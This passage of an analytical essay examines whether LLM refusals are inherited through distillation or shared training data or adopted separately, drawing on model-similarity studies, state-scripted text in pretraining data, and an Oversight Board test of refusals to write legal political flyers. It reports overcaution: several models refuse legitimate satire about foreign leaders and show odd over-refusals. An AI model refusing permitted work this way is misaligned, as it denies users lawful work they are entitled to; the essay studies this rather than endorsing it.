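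Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging whether models share mistakes, since models favour some wrong answers and some answer positions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for this in comparing GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. It kept each model's usual pattern of wrong answers but shuffled which question each answer belonged to. The models seemed to share some confident mistakes, but in a comparison with only 12 such mistakes, the result was not statistically significant.

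*PhyloLM* (2024) and *LLM DNA* (2025) build family trees from models' outputs. *PhyloLM* grouped the Llama models together and gave Mistral, Gemma and Qwen distinct branches. Without using release dates, *LLM DNA* generally recovered the order in which model families developed. These trees are good at showing which models share a base, but they give each model only one line of descent.

Distillation often gives a model a second ancestor. Medieval scribes sometimes copied one manuscript and corrected it against another, so the copy had mistakes from both, and editors can't give it a single place on a family tree. Qwen could likewise have its own branch and still have learned a few hundred refusals from ChatGPT. A tree built only from refusals might look quite different from one built from maths answers, and comparing the two would be a good way to look for borrowed norms.

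### Are models simply becoming more alike?

Models from different developers give similar answers even on subjects unrelated to safety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar their answers were. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with Qwen-Max, where 1 means identical. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The researchers couldn't establish the cause, but they suggest shared data pipelines or contamination by synthetic text. The similarity scores from Lee and colleagues don't establish why models resemble one another either.

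The study compared these scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be low. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a stricter comparison, with answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests, so much of the apparent agreement came from answering the same request. The shared request did not explain all of it, because the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

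Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The 80.5 percent of models' metaphors that make this comparison may therefore come from models copying one another or from an old human habit. A shared refusal to explain poisoning could likewise have either origin.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared models with human writers and found that most pairs of models were more alike than pairs of people, and that models clustered more tightly than people in every language tested. It concluded that English-dominated training can't be the only cause. The findings are consistent with shared data, but similar training methods could also make models choose the safest and most typical answer in any language.

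### Separating inheritance from common pressure

None of these comparisons is enough by itself to tell inherited refusals from refusals that developers adopted separately under similar pressures. Experiments that train a student model on a teacher model's answers can do this, because the researchers control everything else. But these experiments only show what such training can do, so they can't establish how Alibaba or Mistral trained their models.

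Tests such as XSTest penalise over-refusals, so the pressure to score well should make them rarer. If two commercial models share a bizarre over-refusal, their developers probably didn't adopt it to please a benchmark or a customer. Researchers could also compare models on a benchmark's published questions and on new ones of the same kind. A model trained towards the benchmark should refuse the same things as its rivals mainly on the published questions, while inherited refusals should show up on both.

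The timing of changes in refusals could also help. Dai and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test every two weeks and found unannounced changes. GPT-4.1's refusals of text about Israel rose substantially in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion pills, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail such pills. The researchers don't claim that the bill caused the change.

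If a Chinese model began refusing the same text some months later, just after an update, a natural explanation would be that it was trained on GPT-5's recent answers. Texas law or Chinese customers would not easily explain the change. If both models changed in the same week, they would more likely be responding to the same event, since developers need time to collect answers and train on them.

A stronger test would compare companies that sell only at home but have trained on ChatGPT's answers with companies that sell abroad but avoid distillation, as ByteDance reportedly does. The first group has American data without much American commercial pressure. If refusals resembled ChatGPT's mainly in that group, inheritance would be the better explanation. However, few companies disclose enough about their data for researchers to know which group they belong in.

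### Norms in ordinary text

Models can also pick up political norms without training on a chatbot's answers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported that 3.1 million documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, contained long passages matching news that the Chinese state had written or selected. Those documents made up 1.64 percent of the collection's Chinese documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove the material just by blocking official pages.

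The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on government-scripted articles, and afterwards gave it ordinary assistant training in English. After only 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese news on the same subjects and from the same dates had a weaker effect.

Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in Chinese and English. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. In a further test across 37 countries, models tended to describe governments with less press freedom more favourably when the question was in the local language.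 This is a correlation, and people writing in those languages may differ in other ways. The Llama experiment makes the explanation more convincing.

The study measured how favourable the answers were, not how often models refused, but it describes a route that American refusal norms could also take. English web pages include many American company policies, forum rules and newspaper columns about what is offensive. A French model trained on them might learn what Americans consider offensive even if its developer had removed all text written by ChatGPT. A norm learned this way would still count as inherited, because American and French models would have learned it from the same data, but banning distillation would not stop it.

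### American models and foreign kings

Some American models refuse political criticism that American law protects. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* in 2026. For the study, researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the leaders and governments of ten places. The models refused 34 percent of requests about five places that punish criticism of the authorities, including China, Thailand and Cambodia, and 14 percent of requests about five freer places. All the requests were in English and came from Australia, where such flyers are legal.

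Each model received each request five times. The table shows how many flyers about particular leaders three American models refused.

| Target of the flyer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Xi Jinping | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| The king of Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| The king of Cambodia | No figure | 5 | 5 |
| President Donald Trump | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III | 0 | 0 | 0 |

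In one refusal, Gemini wrote that it couldn't produce content that violates lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch. Claude wrote that it couldn't make the requested kind of flyer about Xi "or any other political leader", although it made all five flyers about Trump.

These refusals make it harder to use local law to trace inheritance. If a Thai company's chatbot refused to mock the Thai king, the refusal could have come from Thai law or from Gemini's answers. American law is therefore a poor guide to what a student model would learn from an American one.

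DeepSeek's two models showed much the same pattern as Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They refused 30 and 35 percent of requests about the restrictive places, compared with 4 and 7 percent of requests about the other places. Chinese censorship readily explains a reluctance to criticise Xi, but DeepSeek-V3 also refused a request for a flyer about the Saudi government and mentioned Saudi law. It may have learned this from American models, or all of the models may have been trained on the same news reports about people going to prison for criticising their rulers.

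Developers can evidently prevent such refusals. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the flyers or limericks, and Google probably trained Flash on much of the same text as Pro. Local law doesn't fully explain the refusals either. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, and the difference between Taiwan and other free places was largest for Anthropic's models. The Oversight Board says it can't determine the causes, but suggests that weaker differences may come from training data and more consistent ones from later training.

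### When a developer keeps an inherited refusal

A refusal can be both inherited and independently chosen. Suppose a company in Bengaluru finds that its model won't joke about religion, and traces this to ChatGPT's answers in its training data. The company tests the refusal on Indian users, finds that they approve, and keeps it. Even if ChatGPT had told such jokes, the company would have trained its own model to refuse.

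Countries sometimes choose to keep laws they inherited. In 1927, India's British rulers amended the penal code to ban deliberate insults to religion. Independent India kept the ban, and Parliament carried it over when it replaced the code in 2023. Although the British wrote this rule, it would be odd to say that India merely inherited it.

India's Parliament had the text in front of it, but a developer that has never checked whether its model will write a limerick about a nun hasn't decided whether it should. The developer may have decided that more testing would cost too much, but that is a decision about its budget. If keeping an untested default counted as a choice, every inherited refusal would count as chosen, and the distinction would be useless.

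I think the reply is right, but many real cases fall between the two. A developer may measure its model's over-refusal rate, find that it is 3 percent, and release the model. It has then accepted the overall rate without considering most of the individual refusals. Similarly, the Chinese standard requires developers to test hundreds of questions about politics and discrimination, so they have probably examined their models' refusals on those subjects, but it gives them no reason to check their models' advice about the drinking age in Munich.

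One way to judge such a case is to ask whether the developer would have noticed if the model had behaved differently. DeepSeek would certainly have noticed if R1 had discussed Tiananmen Square freely, but might never have noticed if it had solved a puzzle about a spy instead of refusing. Researchers could also report an odd refusal to the developer and check whether it remains in the next version. Krutrim acted on a similar complaint when users pointed out that its chatbot credited OpenAI, and the company said it removed the dataset responsible. If a developer knows about a refusal, could easily remove it and still keeps it, the refusal is at least partly the developer's own.
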